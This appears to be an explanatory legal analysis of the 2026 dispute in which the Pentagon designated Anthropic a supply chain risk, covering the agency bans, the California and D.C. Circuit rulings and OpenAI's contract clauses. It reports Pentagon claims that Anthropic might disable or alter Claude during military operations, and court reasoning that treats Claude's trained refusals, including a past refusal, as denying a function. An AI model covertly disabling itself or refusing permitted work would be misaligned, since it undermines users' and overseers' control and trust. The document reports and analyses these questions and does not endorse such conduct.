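The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Hegseth threatened on 24 February to use it against Anthropic but never did.

Using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic might not have worked, because Commerce Department rules under the act generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, since it has never supplied a model without one. The government could have answered that the rules let the Commerce Department order a supplier to accept anyway. No court had to decide, because the government never placed an order under the act.

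Like Amodei, some senators thought this threat contradicted the plan to exclude Anthropic as a risk, and they called the combination an "incoherent and extreme position", according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*. If Hegseth feared sabotage, forcing Anthropic to train new models for the military would have given it another reason for resentment and more chances to act on it.

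### The two social media posts

In the Presidential Directive of 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" and said the government would not do business with the company again. He allowed six months for "Agencies like the Department of War" to phase Claude out. He wrote that if Anthropic was not helpful during that time, he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency" against it, with "major civil and criminal consequences". He named no law that gave him these powers or that Anthropic might break.

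His order covered agencies unrelated to defence, which neither supply chain designation could do by itself. But it was addressed to the government and did not forbid private companies from using Claude for their own business.

In a post at 5:14 p.m., the Hegseth Directive, Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the order would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from paying for a Claude subscription to help with its accounts.

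The effect would have been much worse for Anthropic's largest partners, Amazon and Google, which would have had to choose between Anthropic and the US military. Amazon hosts Claude and sells cloud services to the Pentagon, and Google had its own Pentagon AI agreement. Subsidiaries of the two companies each owned at least 10% of Anthropic in April 2026, according to Anthropic's brief.

The post was also contradictory. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, but Claude reached the classified networks through Palantir, a military contractor. Palantir could not have kept providing that service if it had immediately obeyed the ban on dealing with Anthropic.

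Section 3252 and Section 4713 cover what the government buys, directly or through its contractors. Neither lets the Secretary control what those contractors do for other customers. Venable compared Hegseth's order to the 2018 law against Huawei equipment, which applies to contractors' use of the equipment even outside their federal work. Congress explicitly wrote that wider ban into the 2018 law.

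Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. They told the federal court for the Northern District of California that he could not have meant it literally, because he had no power to order it. But the lawyers had refused in March to agree to an injunction against the ban, and Hegseth had still not withdrawn it when the court ruled in August. The ban could have worked even if it was unlawful, because the Pentagon chooses its contractors and could have quietly stopped hiring companies that ignored the order. Several law firms warned clients that they might need to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

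### How the agencies responded

Many agencies cut off Claude immediately. On the day of the posts, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI platform for federal agencies, and announced it was removing the company from its government-wide price list. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, blocked access the same day. A State Department message told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub [subcontractor]".

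The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude. On Monday 2 March, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was ending its use of Anthropic's products. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, and Homeland Security's leaders told staff to block Anthropic's tools with a firewall.

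Agencies generally cited Trump's order as their reason for the cut-offs, some of which may not have been permanent. The California court found that five agencies, including Veterans Affairs and NASA, had taken steps to comply, but the court could not tell from the record whether they had made final decisions.

### Michael's reasons for the designation

The Pentagon still needed a formal designation, and the reasons for it came almost entirely from Michael's memorandum of 2 March. Michael wrote it while still negotiating with Anthropic. The department's regulations assigned the risk assessment to its intelligence chief, but Michael later said that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for supply chain risks from AI.

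He argued on technical grounds that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that outsiders cannot easily see how they work. He wrote that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its limits. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The Pentagon, he wrote, would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or secret means of access.

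Michael said Anthropic in particular had become a threat because of its conduct during the talks. He cited its insistence on terms stricter than the law, the approval role he said it had wanted, its statements to the press, and its executive's question about the military operation.

The technical argument also applies to OpenAI, Google and xAI, because their models are hard to inspect and they train new versions too. The government later accepted that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. It also stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already running on military systems, and pointed instead to changes the company might make in future versions.

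The remaining issue was trust. Trust matters when a buyer cannot fully check a product, and an officer might reasonably worry more about a supplier that objects to the military's plans than about one that supports them. But Anthropic had stated its objections openly, while a company planning sabotage would have had good reason to accept the Pentagon's terms and keep quiet. Michael's last two reasons also make a supplier look dangerous for criticising the government or asking a question, which would discourage other suppliers from reporting real problems.

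### The designation and the removal order

Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March on the recommendation of his acquisition chief and chief information officer. They relied on Michael's memorandum, written on the first working day after Hegseth publicly ordered Anthropic's designation. The file also contained an outside vendor's background report on Anthropic, dated 26 February, but the California court found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described.

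The written notice under Section 4713 covered all of Anthropic's products that met the law's definitions and took effect immediately. Hegseth skipped the 30-day warning by declaring an urgent national security interest in one sentence, without explanation. Anthropic pointed out that he was leaving Claude in military use for up to six months. His defenders could argue that the Pentagon urgently needed to stop becoming more dependent on Claude, even if removing it would take time, but Hegseth did not give that reason in his determination.

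He also sent six congressional committees identical letters that did not discuss the milder measures he had considered. On 19 March, ten days after Anthropic sued, the Pentagon gave the company the reasons for the Section 4713 designation. According to Bot Mutiny, Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider.

The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September. The California court dates the memorandum 5 March, while Anthropic's brief and Bot Mutiny's account of the D.C. Circuit's opinion give 6 March. The order covered every Pentagon system and network, not only the national security systems that Section 3252 protects. Officials also had to take Anthropic off lists of approved products and write the restriction into all current and future defence contracts.

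The Pentagon also cancelled its agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million. NTD reported that, as the D.C. Circuit noted, the Pentagon had by April begun removing Claude and forbidden contractors to use Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work.

### What could a contractor still do?

Suppose an aerospace company has built Claude into mission-planning software for a Pentagon missile programme. Its engineers also use an ordinary Claude subscription to help write the programme's code. Its sales staff use Claude to write to airlines.

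| Measure | Claude inside the missile software | Claude as a coding tool for the missile programme | Claude for letters to airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the missile contract | Forbidden if the new terms exclude Claude | Allowed unless the new terms forbid it | Allowed |
| Debarring Anthropic | Mostly forbidden for new subcontracts over $45,000 | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Section 3252 | Forbidden | Allowed, according to the Justice Department | Allowed |
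| Section 4713 | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| Defense Production Act | Allowed, and Anthropic might have to supply it | Allowed | Allowed |
| Presidential Directive | Forbidden after the phase-out | Unclear | Allowed |
| Hegseth Directive, read literally | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the California court that the Section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could still forbid this, but only under a different power.

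The government took a stricter position on Section 4713. It told the D.C. Circuit that contractors may not use Anthropic's products "while working on Department contracts", which seems to include the engineers' coding tool. TechNet similarly reads the regulations as covering anything a company uses to perform the contract. The difference matters because the Section 4713 designation is the one that survived in court.

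The company could still use Claude for its airline customers, but it would have to keep that work separate from its military work. An engineer who moves between civilian and military projects might use the wrong tool by mistake, or reuse code that Claude had helped write. Some companies may decide the separation is not worth the trouble. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

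## Have the courts upheld the government's measures?

The courts have upheld one of the government's measures and rejected most of the others. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled against the Section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, and Trump's order to the agencies. In September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the Section 4713 designation 2–1. The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, but other agencies may use it, and contractors may use it in their private business.

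### Why are there two cases?

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March 2026 because no single court could hear its whole complaint. Only the D.C. Circuit can review a Section 4713 exclusion. But it is an appeals court, and as Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains, it generally can't be the first court to hear other disputes under federal law. Anthropic therefore challenged the Section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit and everything else in a trial court in San Francisco.

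Neither court has to follow the other's rulings. Appeals from the California judge's decisions go to the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, and only the Supreme Court can settle a disagreement between the Ninth Circuit and the D.C. Circuit.

### The March injunction

Judge Rita Lin is hearing the California case. On 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects one side until the court reaches a final decision. It stopped the government from carrying out the Presidential Directive, the Hegseth Directive and the Section 3252 designation. The order put both sides back where they had been on 27 February, before the two social media posts.

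Lin did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The Pentagon remained free to switch to other suppliers or take any other lawful step it could have taken before the posts, including ending Anthropic's contract in the ordinary way.

The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, but did not ask for an emergency order suspending the injunction. Both sides later asked the Ninth Circuit to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and it agreed. The injunction therefore stayed in force through the spring and summer, and no higher court decided whether Lin was right.

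### Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech?

Both sides then asked Lin for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial when nobody disputes the important facts. Parloff (2026) live-blogged the 30 July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Lin ruled almost entirely for Anthropic on 27 August.

The First Amendment forbids the government to retaliate against people or companies for protected speech. Under the test Lin used, Anthropic had to show that:

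- it had engaged in protected speech;
- the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking;
- the speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in that response.

If Anthropic showed all this, the government had to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway.

The government argued that the case involved only a contract negotiation, not speech, but Lin disagreed. The Supreme Court held in *Janus* (2018) that a union's bargaining with a public employer can raise matters of great public concern. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), it held that officials cannot avoid the First Amendment by attacking a speaker's business relationships. The government did not contest the second part of the test, and 38 people working in AI told the court that the government's actions discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks.

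On the remaining question, the government's motive, Lin relied on the wording and timing of the two posts, which came a day after Amodei's public refusal. Hegseth complained of Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and both he and Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took that accusation to refer to public pressure, because the private talks had been respectful and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

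Her reading of "strong-arm" is doubtful. Trump wrote that Anthropic was trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", which sounds like a complaint about the contract. The Michael memorandum supports her conclusion better, because it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the formal reasons for the designation.

The government replied that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this for two main reasons. Government lawyers had written that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed, so she concluded that accepting the all-lawful-uses clause would not have changed the decision. She also found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute reached the press, although the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two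 years.

The second reason is stronger because Hegseth had threatened to designate Anthropic only if it refused the clause. This suggests that Anthropic would have avoided the designation by accepting, whatever his lawyers wrote months later.

The government also wanted the court to apply a more lenient test, from the Supreme Court's 1968 *Pickering* decision. Under that test, courts weigh a person's right to speak against the government's practical needs when the government acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that *Pickering* did not apply, because the government had done much more than drop a supplier. It had shut Anthropic out of every agency and told private companies to cut ties with it. She added that Anthropic would win under *Pickering* too.

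At the hearing, the government's lawyer was asked about a much simpler case, whether an agency could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no, but Lin thought the answer was plainly no.

### Was Anthropic entitled to a hearing first?

The Fifth Amendment requires due process, which usually means that the government must warn people and listen to them before it takes away something the law protects. Under the "stigma-plus" rule, damage to a reputation triggers this protection only if the person or company also loses a legal right or benefit. Lin found that Anthropic had suffered both kinds of harm, because the government had labelled it an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work.

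Lin relied on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had placed Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for certain government contracts. Lin read that case and earlier ones about terrorist organisations to mean that the government must normally show a company its unclassified evidence and let it answer before labelling it a security risk, and can skip this step only if it has a specific reason for urgency.

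Warning Anthropic beforehand could have prevented a mistake. Michael had written that the company might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic could have answered that claim, and the government later stopped defending it. Lin saw no emergency that ruled out a warning, because the Pentagon decides when to install each new model. Secrecy didn't rule one out either, since the government eventually filed the entire record on the court's public docket.

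### Did the designation satisfy Section 3252?

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk. She read Section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, while Anthropic had disagreed openly about contract terms. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms. If it did, the Secretary could avoid the normal protections for contractors whenever he found a vendor difficult.

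The government urged Lin to defer to the Pentagon's expertise in predicting such risks. She answered that even the greatest deference would not help the government, because nobody had given a reason to expect Anthropic to commit sabotage in secret.

Hegseth also skipped required steps. He stated that milder measures were not reasonably available, but the record contains no discussion of any. Lin inferred that he had copied the statute's wording without considering alternatives. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government conceded procedural errors, which Lin held were not harmless.

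She also found the designation "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision that ignores something important or contradicts the evidence. In her view, national security was a pretext for making a public example of the company. She cited Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, Michael's "very close" email of 4 March, and the government's later talks with Anthropic about Mythos, a new model the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity.

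The talks about Mythos are weaker evidence than the email. They took place after the decision, and an agency might value a model for finding flaws in software while still distrusting its maker's role in military operations.

### Was Hegseth's post a legal order?

The government no longer defended Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. It argued instead that Lin had nothing to review, because courts review only an agency's final actions and Hegseth could not have meant to issue an order beyond his powers.

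Lin replied that the decision was final because a cabinet secretary had announced it in unqualified terms, with immediate effect. It did not matter that he announced it on social media and never completed any formal process. Under the government's argument, the more obviously illegal an order was, the harder it would be to challenge. Lin wrote that this would defeat the purpose of letting courts review whether agencies obey the law.

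### What did Anthropic not win?

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude. This is compatible with the rest of the judgment, because a president may have the power to direct what agencies buy and still violate the First Amendment by using it to punish a critic.

Some agencies also won. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence against four defendants, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board. Anthropic separately claimed that agencies had cut it off without legal authority. On that claim, Lin ruled for the agencies that had taken only temporary steps.

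The judge repeated that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. Her judgment still allows it to refuse to buy Claude, provided it does so through lawful procurement and not to punish Anthropic's speech.

### The refusal of a stay in Washington

In the Washington case, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 11 March to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the court reviewed it. Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported.

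Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The judges may have considered the harm contained because Lin's injunction was already blocking the wider measures. The government was appealing that injunction, according to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

Refusing to suspend a measure does not decide whether it is lawful. In the same order, the judges called the questions "novel and difficult" and expedited the case, according to NTD. Henderson, one of the three judges who refused the stay, later voted to strike the designation down. Still, the order contained a hint of the majority's eventual view. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the judges describing Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for Hegseth's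 decision.

### The May argument

At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth on supply risk. Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg reported. Henderson thought Hegseth's decision was a spectacular overreach.

Two days later, the judges asked both sides for more written argument. On 3 June, Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation, and Anthropic appears to have filed its second petition to challenge that refusal. The D.C. Circuit joined the two petitions on 24 June and ordered another round of briefs, which Henderson considered unnecessary.

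### The September ruling

Judge Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, joined by Judge Rao, rejected both petitions on 25 September. The court held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk under Section 4713. It also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorise the designation. That was enough for her to side with Anthropic, so she did not address free speech, as Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) notes. Her dissent therefore supports neither Lin nor the majority on whether the government punished Anthropic for speaking.

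### Can openly refusing a task be "manipulation"?

Lin and the D.C. Circuit interpreted different laws, so both could be right about what counts as a supply chain risk. Section 4713, the broader of the two, covers anyone who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use.

Anthropic argued that this list still concerned people with hostile motives. The majority relied on the ordinary meanings of the words, according to the trade group CCIA. It defined "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", neither of which requires a bad motive. The majority focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

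Suppose an officer asks Claude to plan a cyberattack and the model refuses because of its training. Under the majority's definitions, Anthropic has manipulated the product's design by training it that way and has denied the officer a function. The definitions apply even though the company announced the restriction in advance and believed it was preventing harm.

The wording gives the majority some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item on the list, and it wrote "any person" where the older law used "adversary". But "otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage and malicious functions, and judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind.

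Henderson read it that way, and concluded from the law's history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce terms that the Pentagon finds too restrictive is certain to count as a manipulator. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements described different threats.

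The fears about Kaspersky and Huawei that led to the law fit Henderson's reading better. This does not settle the question, because Congress sometimes writes a law more broadly than the problem that prompted it. But the majority's definition also covers a great deal of ordinary product design. For example, it would cover a company that sells the Pentagon a phone with certain apps blocked, because that company has arranged the product to decline a use.

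The Secretary must show that the definition is met and also rule out milder measures. How much the second requirement protects a supplier depends on how closely judges examine his findings.

### How far should judges trust the Pentagon?

The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon "more deference" because the case involved "assessments of national security". The majority thought balancing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. Lin also accepted that courts owe deference on national security, but she first wanted evidence that Hegseth's fear of sabotage was reasonable.

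Both courts recognized that nobody can fully inspect a large language model. Lin thought this could not justify singling out Anthropic, because the government admitted that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. She thought the government's remaining objection was to the company's attitude. Katsas and Rao thought it reasonable to worry about an opaque model from a company the Pentagon did not trust.

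Katsas also discussed Claude's "constitution", a set of principles that Anthropic uses to train the model, and quoted Amodei's description of giving Claude "a coherent, wholesome, and balanced psychology". A commander could reasonably wonder how a model trained this way, or any other developer's model, would respond to an order to attack. That is a reason to test them all before excluding one supplier.

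The courts also treated past refusals differently. The majority counted them against Anthropic, but Lin gave little weight to the episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was probably one of those refusals.

They also disagreed about milder measures. The majority accepted the Pentagon's wish for a "clean break". Lin noted that Michael's memorandum never mentioned any difficulty with subcontractors and that the ordinary debarment rules already restrict them. The Washington judges may have had a fuller explanation, because they were apparently also reviewing Hegseth's June decision.

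Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, agrees with Lin that the government cannot end a court's review by invoking "national security." But he objects that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when it relies on a supplier with its own restrictions. That uncertainty was a sound reason to find another supplier, but it less clearly justified calling Anthropic a supply chain risk.

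### Was it the speech or the contract?

The two courts disagreed on free speech, though they considered the same events. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that excluding the company was a serious penalty, but he found no causal connection between the two. In his account, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential.

Katsas pointed to the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a contract anyway. In January 2026 Amodei published his essay on the dangers of military AI, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. The Pentagon acted against Anthropic only after Amodei rejected the all-lawful-uses clause. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, writing that such rhetoric is "seldom" a sound basis for judging whether the government acted lawfully. He added that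 Hegseth's post also complained directly about the term Anthropic had refused.

This is persuasive evidence that Anthropic's general views on AI did not cause the designation. It is less useful against Lin's theory that the government resented the company for making this dispute public. The January essay appeared before the dispute was widely known, so the Pentagon's patience then does not show how it would react to public criticism in February.

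The courts also described the burden of proof differently. Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. In the passage Reason quotes, Katsas said that Anthropic had to prove the speech caused the exclusion. This difference can decide the case when a decision has mixed motives, as this one probably did.

Hegseth's ultimatum suggests that he would have punished a company that refused the clause but never spoke to a reporter, and perhaps spared one that accepted the clause but criticised the Pentagon on television every week. This supports Katsas. But the ultimatum came after weeks of press coverage, and without that coverage the threat might have been less severe, even for the quiet company.

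The two rulings can be partly reconciled if the Pentagon dropped Anthropic because the company refused the clause, but the government also tried to cut it off from civilian agencies and private customers because of anger at its public criticism. Lin's case covered those wider measures, and the D.C. Circuit's did not. The explanation doesn't fully reconcile the rulings because Lin also found the Section 3252 designation retaliatory, and Hegseth signed it on the same day as the Section 4713 designation, with Michael's memorandum supporting both.

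The majority concluded that speech was not the reason for the exclusion, but Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the ruling could still make contractors more careful about publicising disagreements with the Pentagon. A supplier that wants to refuse a contract term has good reason not to anger officials further by making the dispute public.

### Was a hearing afterwards enough?

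Hegseth had skipped the advance warning by declaring the matter urgent. The majority found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to object.

The constitutional dispute is over whether the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic first and give it a hearing afterward. A later hearing is fairer than none, but the exclusion was already harming Anthropic's business, and an official who has publicly called his decision final is unlikely to change his mind. Lin found no urgency when she examined the parallel designation. If the full D.C. Circuit takes the case, it may have to explain why the Pentagon should have warned Hesai in advance but not Anthropic.

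### The request for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider the case or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it. It argued that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argued that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court decisions, the D.C. Circuit's own precedents and Lin's August judgment.

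The conflict with the precedents could matter more than the conflict with Lin's ruling, because a full court often takes a case to keep its own decisions consistent, while an appeals court does not have to agree with a trial judge in another state. Supporters who urged the full court to take this case included former defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

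Morse argued in Lawfare on 20 November that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that its judges are willing to overrule their colleagues on presidential power. But full-court rehearings are rare, and three successes reveal little about the odds unless we know how many similar requests the court turned down. Henderson's dissent and the breadth of the majority's definition are probably better reasons to expect a rehearing.

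The court does not appear to have decided by early December whether to rehear the case. The exclusion would stay in force during a rehearing unless the judges suspended it. If they refuse to rehear the case, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take it.

### Which measures are in force now?

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Section 4713 designation | In force. The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September. |
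| Section 3252 designation | Not in force. Lin set it aside on 27 August. |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Not in force. Lin held that it exceeded his powers and violated the Constitution. |
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Claude | Not in force against most of the agencies Anthropic sued. Lin found that it was retaliation for speech and that Anthropic had received no hearing. |
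| Compelling Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act | Never used. |

No appeal from Lin's August judgment was publicly known by early December. The government normally has 60 days to appeal, which would have put the deadline in late October, though some motions can extend it. Its earlier appeal against the March injunction was still on hold in August. The D.C. Circuit's ruling removed the original reason for the hold, but the Ninth Circuit does not appear to have decided anything since. That appeal may no longer matter much, because a final judgment usually replaces a preliminary injunction.

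Winning in California did little to restore Anthropic's Pentagon business, because the Section 4713 designation covers nearly everything the Section 3252 designation did, and more. The win does let civilian agencies buy Claude again, although nobody can make them do so, and it lets military contractors use Claude in their private business without breaking an order from Hegseth.

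## What terms did other AI developers accept?

Eight companies have agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. OpenAI has published the main clauses of its contract, and reporters have obtained a few sentences of Google's. The terms of the other six are secret. Only one published clause, a ban on surveillance of Americans, seems to go well beyond existing law. OpenAI and the Pentagon added it on 2 March 2026, three days after their first deal.

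### OpenAI's deal of 27 February

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted the all-lawful-uses clause for classified work before OpenAI did. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported the xAI agreement on 23 February. At that point one source thought OpenAI was "not close to getting a deal", although the Pentagon had contacted it "with a new sense of urgency". Administration officials insisted that OpenAI and Google would have to accept the same clause.

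OpenAI accepted it four days later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called the deal "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted the next day, lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems, in which a government scores its citizens' behaviour. The company wrote that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. But the contract language on the same page starts by permitting "all lawful purposes", and the restrictions that follow are narrower than the red lines.

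### What does the weapons clause forbid?

The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's models to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but this applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Few rules require such control. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's 2023 directive lets senior officials approve a weapon that attacks without human involvement. OpenAI's clause probably wouldn't stop the Pentagon from using its models to direct a weapon approved this way, whereas Anthropic's limit would still have prohibited using Claude.

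Under the clause, breaking a Pentagon policy on human control could now also be a breach of contract, and OpenAI says it could then terminate the agreement. The wording on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions for which existing rules already require a human's approval.

OpenAI also says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by changing its own rules. The published text only partly supports this. The sentence on testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, which gives OpenAI a good argument that the Pentagon must keep testing to that standard, but the sentence on human control has no date. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) emphasizes the words "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", and "applicable law" would normally mean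 the law in force at the time. The issue became practical in June, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

The company's other assurance is that its models run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This keeps ChatGPT's technology out of a drone, but a model in a data centre could still choose the drone's targets.

### What does the surveillance clause forbid?

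The original clause restricted the Pentagon very little. It required intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA and other rules the Pentagon already had to follow. It prohibited police work inside the United States except where the law allows it. It also banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but almost any surveillance programme has some constraint, even if it is only the need for a manager's approval.

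None of this mentioned data from brokers, the issue over which Anthropic's talks reportedly collapsed. OpenAI's original terms would probably have let a Pentagon agency use purchased records to profile five million people if government lawyers approved.

The amendment of 2 March added two sentences. Under one, the models shall not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The other records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". SiliconANGLE (2026) considered the mention of commercial data one of the most important changes.

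Read naturally, the new text forbids the five million profiles, even if buying the records was legal. It is stricter than Anthropic's limit in one way, because it omits the word "mass" and so protects even a single American. It is also clearer about whom it protects, since "U.S. persons" in surveillance law includes citizens and permanent residents but not, for example, a foreign student in Boston.

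The new text has two weaknesses. The first is that it begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so Pentagon lawyers could argue that it bans only surveillance that is already illegal. OpenAI would have a good reply, because that reading would make the reference to commercial data almost pointless, and courts usually avoid reading a contract in a way that makes some of its words redundant.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a bigger gap because they may not cover Americans whose records turn up while an analyst is tracking a foreigner. Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon's AI contracts allow such "incidental, non-targeted surveillance".

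OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. This promise may matter more than the wording of the ban, because it would presumably cover the Defense Intelligence Agency, which buys Americans' location data. But the promise is in neither of the published sentences, and The Intercept (2026) noted that outsiders could not tell whether it was binding. Katrina Mulligan, an OpenAI executive, told one critic that she was not "obligated to share contract language". She added that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

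When OpenAI announced its original deal, The Decoder reported that everyone was trying to work out why the Pentagon had accepted restrictions from OpenAI that it refused from Anthropic. It is fairly easy to explain why the Pentagon accepted the original clauses, since they left nearly every decision to the Pentagon and its lawyers. It is harder to explain why it accepted the amendment. The Pentagon may have relied on the amendment's qualifying words, or it may have trusted OpenAI more than Anthropic.

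Officials may also have softened their position for every lab. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer all labs the same terms, and two days after the amendment, Michael told Amodei that they were "very close". He could have been offering Anthropic similar language, but neither side has published that draft.

### "Safety theater"

Amodei wrote his leaked memo on 27 February, before OpenAI had published any of its contract, so he was judging the deal from early announcements and from what the Pentagon had offered Anthropic. His phrase "safety theater" described the original clauses quite well, because they looked like limits but mostly repeated rules that the Pentagon already had to follow or could rewrite. The phrase is less fair to the amended surveillance clause, but the published weapons clause has not changed.

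OpenAI responds that the wording of the terms is only one of its protections. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the software that filters what its models do, and that security-cleared OpenAI staff will stay involved. It accused other labs of relying mainly on usage policies and said they had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work.

That is a reasonable criticism of Anthropic, which has told the courts that it cannot see what military users ask Claude to do. Anthropic got stricter promises from its customers than OpenAI did, but had little means of checking them. OpenAI says it can check the promises it accepted, but that is an advantage only if the checks work on a classified network.

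### What do the released contracts show?

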